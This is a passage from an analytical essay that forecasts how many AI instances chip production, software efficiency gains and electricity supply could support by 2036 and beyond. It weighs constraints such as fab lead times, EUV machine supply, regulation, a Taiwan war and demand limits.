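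If AGI arrives in January 2028, the same assumption breaks down. Infinitely many of these shrinking doubling times add up to only six years, so output would become infinite at the start of 2036. Long before that, the supply of lithography machines and the time it takes to build a fab would limit growth.

The two-year lag could be too short. Chips also need data centres, and Epoch AI notes that the largest take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, should open in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after Meta began work on it. But companies could spread their chips over smaller sites, which are faster to build.

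Suppliers may also wait before they build. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, factories for data-centre equipment pay for themselves over decades, so at normal profit margins they make sense only if demand for AI lasts 10 to 30 years. In the early 2000s, makers of gas turbines such as GE and Siemens expanded for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed, and the spare capacity almost bankrupted them. The lag therefore starts when suppliers believe the demand will last, which could be before AGI arrives or some time after.

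But existing fabs could raise their output during the lag. If better designs, higher yields and wafers diverted from phone chips doubled output in the second year and tripled it from the third, the stock would reach 7.0 by 2036 without any new fabs, twice the 3.5 it would reach with constant output.

### From chips to instances

The ratios in the table are too high to apply directly to the forecast of 2.5 billion H100e in 2035. That forecast assumes spending on AI data centres rises steadily to $2 trillion a year. With computing getting 30% cheaper each year, output would already grow by about 40% a year, so an explosion would add only the difference between 40% growth and doubling.

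The next table therefore starts from the $2 trillion path. Output grows 40% a year until the lag ends, then doubles every year or every six months. As before, half of the chips do inference at a fifth of their 16-bit peak. The last three columns give the number of instances running at once at the start of 2036 for low, middle and high baselines. The low baseline assumes each instance needs as much computing power as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the middle baseline as much as GPT-5 at 100 tokens a second, and the high baseline only as much as Llama-2 7B.

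| Case | Chips sold in 2035 (H100e) | Stock (H100e) | Brain-sized | GPT-5-sized | Llama-2-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explosion | 0.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 250 million | 10 billion | 180 billion |
| AGI 2031, yearly doubling | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion | 460 million | 18 billion | 330 billion |
| AGI 2028, yearly doubling | 6.2 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 50 billion | 900 billion |
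| AGI 2031, half-yearly doubling | 12.9 billion | 18 billion | 1.8 billion | 70 billion | 1.3 trillion |

An industrial explosion would multiply the counts by 1.8, 5 or 7, while the choice of which kind of instance to count changes them by a factor of 700. Using the simpler model's multiplier of 2.6 would have given 650 million brain-sized instances instead of 460 million, which is a small difference compared with that factor of 700.

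AGI in 2028 gives fewer chips than AGI in 2031 with half-yearly doubling, even though its ratio in the simple model was higher. The explosion would start from a smaller stock, about 100 million H100e at the start of 2028 compared with 400 million at the start of 2031.

The last row is hard to believe. If ASML expands as planned, chips get no better than Rubin, and all the world's EUV machines work on AI, they could support about 520 million H100e a year in 2035. Selling 12.9 billion would take 25 times as much computing power per machine, or gains of 43% a year for nine years, while speed per unit of chip area has been improving by 35% a year. The 2.1 billion in the first explosion case would take only a fourfold gain, or 17% a year. The 6.2 billion in the 2028 case would take 32% a year, close to the recent rate, or less if AI helps ASML and new toolmakers build many more machines.

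Money would be less of an obstacle. At $2,700 per H100e, including the data centre, the 2.1 billion chips would cost about $5.8 trillion, or roughly 5% of today's world output. Buyers who expected each brain-sized instance to replace several workers would probably pay that. The half-yearly case would cost around $35 trillion at that price, though automated factories should make the chips cheaper.

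### Software arrives first

Software can improve without new factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and robot technology doubles every one to four years.

Suppose the first AGI arrives in January 2031 and each instance needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The world's 400 million H100e could run about 40 million instances. AI researchers then fit three years of progress into one, the most likely outcome in Davidson and Houlden's estimate, and each year of progress cuts the computation per instance by a factor of three. By January 2032 an instance needs

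10¹⁵ ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

which is within the range for GPT-5 at 100 tokens a second. The table follows both routes, with yearly doubling of chip output from 2033 and no further software progress after the first year.

| Start of | Chip stock (H100e) | Instances, more chips only | Instances, more chips and better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.4 billion | 40 million | 40 million |
| 2032 | 0.6 billion | 60 million | 1.6 billion |
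| 2033 | 0.9 billion | 90 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2034 | 1.4 billion | 140 million | 3.8 billion |
| 2035 | 2.5 billion | 250 million | 6.7 billion |
| 2036 | 4.6 billion | 460 million | 12 billion |

When the first new fab opens in 2033, the number of instances has already risen more than 50-fold, almost entirely because of software. By 2036 the total is about 50 times the 250 million that the world could run without AGI. Software contributes a factor of 27 and the extra chips a factor of 1.8. Owners could add another factor of 1.5 without new fabs by moving chips from training to inference, raising inference's share of the stock from half to three quarters.

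This software progress corresponds to moving from the brain-sized column to the GPT-5-sized column in the earlier table of counts, so multiplying the GPT-5-sized counts by 27 would count the same gain twice.

Whether software progress could sustain itself depends on how much better algorithms get when research effort doubles. If they get at least twice as good, the same chips can run at least twice as many AI researchers, whose work doubles the quality again, and so on until something else runs short. If each doubling of effort improves algorithms by only half a doubling, the gains shrink at each step. One doubling of researchers then leads to further gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a doubling and so on, which add up to one more doubling. Studies of past research leave the size of the improvement uncertain. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance it is large enough for progress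 to sustain itself, though it could also be too small.

The factor of three a year may be too low. 80,000 Hours notes that the number of copies the same chips can run at a fixed level of ability has often grown more than tenfold a year. Part of that growth may reflect lower profit margins, since analysts infer it from prices. And if companies used the gains to run larger models, the number of instances might hardly change.

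Davidson and Houlden thought it possible that research would fit ten years of progress into one. If each year of progress cuts the compute an instance needs by a factor of three, ten years would cut it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to less than 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Llama-2 7B needs about 80 times as much to write 100 tokens a second. It is hard to see how such a small system could do a professional's work, so progress on that scale would have to produce mostly better AI rather than more instances.

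Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could eventually multiply what a given amount of computing power achieves by about 10¹². A person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would be trained with 10²⁹, so matching human learning efficiency would be a 10⁵ gain. The paper multiplies this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution did not design the brain to learn efficiently. The GPT-6 figure is probably too high. Sharma puts a frontier training run in 2026 at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cut the 10⁵ gain to about 300. Most of the estimate also concerns training, so it is of little use for working out how many instances the chips could run.

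### Reasons to expect more

Shiller calls his scenarios lower bounds. They assume that hardware improves step by step, but he allows that a new approach, with chips and software designed for each other, might bring a sudden jump. He also thinks annual spending on chips could exceed the $5 trillion assumed in his most optimistic scenario if AI proves good at replacing office workers.

The history of chipmaking somewhat supports the idea that more research would help a lot. According to 80,000 Hours, research effort on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers would increase the effort far more than 18-fold. But over those four decades, engineers had time to test each generation before starting on the next, and AI researchers would still have to wait about three months for each batch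 of experimental wafers.

The largest published forecast comes from GATE. Its default settings give 500 billion AI workers 15 years after AI can first do a tenth of all economically important tasks. Most of this growth comes from investment in chips, without a software explosion. Unless AI can already do a tenth of those tasks, the forecast date falls several years after 2035. GATE also leaves out the limits that lithography machines and construction times would place on growth.

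### What could hold it back

Shiller doubts that AGI would change the world immediately, because companies would take time to deploy it and it wouldn't remove limits on infrastructure and supply chains. He thinks his estimates for 2030 might be reasonably reliable even if AGI arrives in 2027. That fits the simple model, in which AGI in 2028 leads to no extra chips before 2030, but it leaves out the software route.

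Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion everywhere, and adds that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. This argument is much weaker for chips, because ASML makes all the EUV machines, and a handful of companies, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, make the advanced processors and memory. A few governments could therefore hold back chip production without a worldwide agreement, for instance by restricting machine exports.

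Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival, including weapons. A government that feared falling that far behind would be reluctant to restrain its own industry.

A war over Taiwan would do more damage than regulation, since most of TSMC's advanced fabs are there. Suppose AGI arrives in January 2031, and a war cuts world chip output by nine tenths from the start of 2033 to the end of 2035. In the simple model, the stock in 2036 would be 2.15, compared with 3.5 without an explosion or a war and 9.0 with an explosion but no war. Most of the chips already sold would be running in data centres elsewhere, so the number of instances would not collapse. But owners couldn't replace chips that failed, and if chips lasted five years, the stock would fall to 1.15. The software running on the surviving chips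 could still improve.

Governments or companies might also slow AI development on purpose. On the $2 trillion path with yearly doubling, postponing AGI from 2028 to 2031 would reduce the stock in 2036 from 12.5 billion H100e to 4.6 billion. A pause in software research after AGI would have a larger effect on the number of instances, keeping it at about 460 million instead of 12 billion. It would also be harder to enforce, because satellites can detect a gigawatt data centre or a new fab, but researchers, human or AI, can work on algorithms on any cluster.

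Demand for chips could also run out, once another chip would earn less than it cost. 80,000 Hours expects investors to turn to robots at that point. Robots need chips too, but one that folds laundry or welds pipes may need far less computing power than an AI doing a research scientist's work.

If AI replaced most workers, people might also be unable to buy what AI produced. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would first rise in jobs that AI can't do, that more than half of Americans own over $100,000 in assets, which would gain greatly in value, and that governments already collect about a quarter of output in taxes and redistribute most of that revenue. These arguments work best for rich countries. Shiller thinks the size of the global middle class will strongly affect how many AI companions and assistants people buy. If the gains went to a few owners, he expects less effort to go into consumer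 products and more into AI workers and researchers, so the total number of instances could stay high while the mix changed.

An industrial explosion would barely increase the number of digital minds in his median forecast, because people would have no more hours in the day to spend with them. The 12 billion instances in the combined estimate would have to work mostly for companies, governments and other AI systems.

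### How far electricity would allow it to go

Electricity would not limit any of the explosions in the table by 2036. If an H100e needs between 34 and 100 watts in 2035, the stock of 4.6 billion would use 160 to 460 gigawatts, or 5% to 14% of what the world generates now. The 12.5 billion chips in the 2028 case would use 12% to 37%. The number of power stations would also have multiplied, although Binder's timetable for them is based on American data, and world generation might grow more slowly.

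To estimate the ceiling, Forethought assumed that AI chips could one day use 10% to 30% of all electricity. It put their share at 0.1% to 0.3% in March 2025 and concluded that it could grow 100-fold. The 26 million to 34 million H100e running in September 2026 draw 0.7 to 1.1 kilowatts each and together use 0.5% to 1.1% of all electricity, so the share can now grow only 10- to 60-fold.

In the next table, AI uses a fifth of the electricity at the efficiency expected for 2035. Solar panels that convert 20% of the sunlight reaching them would average about 37 watts per square metre, allowing for nights and clouds. Panels on 1% of the world's land, an area slightly smaller than Mongolia, would therefore generate about 55 terawatts. The last row uses Forethought's estimate that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold.

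| Electricity supply | H100e it could power | Brain-sized instances | GPT-5-sized instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's generation, 3.4 TW | 7–20 billion | 0.7–2 billion | 30–80 billion |
| Solar panels on 1% of land, 55 TW | 110–320 billion | 11–32 billion | 0.4–1.3 trillion |
| 3,000 times today's generation, 10,000 TW | 20–60 trillion | 2–6 trillion | 80–240 trillion |

If the stock doubled every year from 4.6 billion in 2036, it would reach the middle row in the early 2040s and the last row around 2050. The last row is probably out of reach for solar power on the ground. At 37 watts per square metre, 10,000 terawatts would need panels covering nearly twice the world's land area. Forethought set aside human constraints, but covering most of the oceans would also leave little sunlight for marine life.

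The number of brain-sized instances also depends on how much computation a brain does. Sharma uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure. Sharma calculates that running one such AI for each of 10 billion people would take about half of the world's current energy use, including fuel for transport and heating, if chips achieved 10¹³ operations per joule in practice, and 5% if they achieved 10¹⁴.

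Better chips would raise each row of the table. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that chips of the current type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would be about 20 times as efficient by 2035, leaving room for roughly another tenfold improvement. Beyond that, engineers would need a different kind of chip. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at normal temperatures. If one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, chips could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, around 3 million times today's 10¹³. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go further, but nobody has built a practical AI chip that way.

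Once the Earth's sunlight ran short, additional power would have to come from space. Forethought estimates that collecting all the energy the sun gives off would increase the supply by another factor of about a billion.
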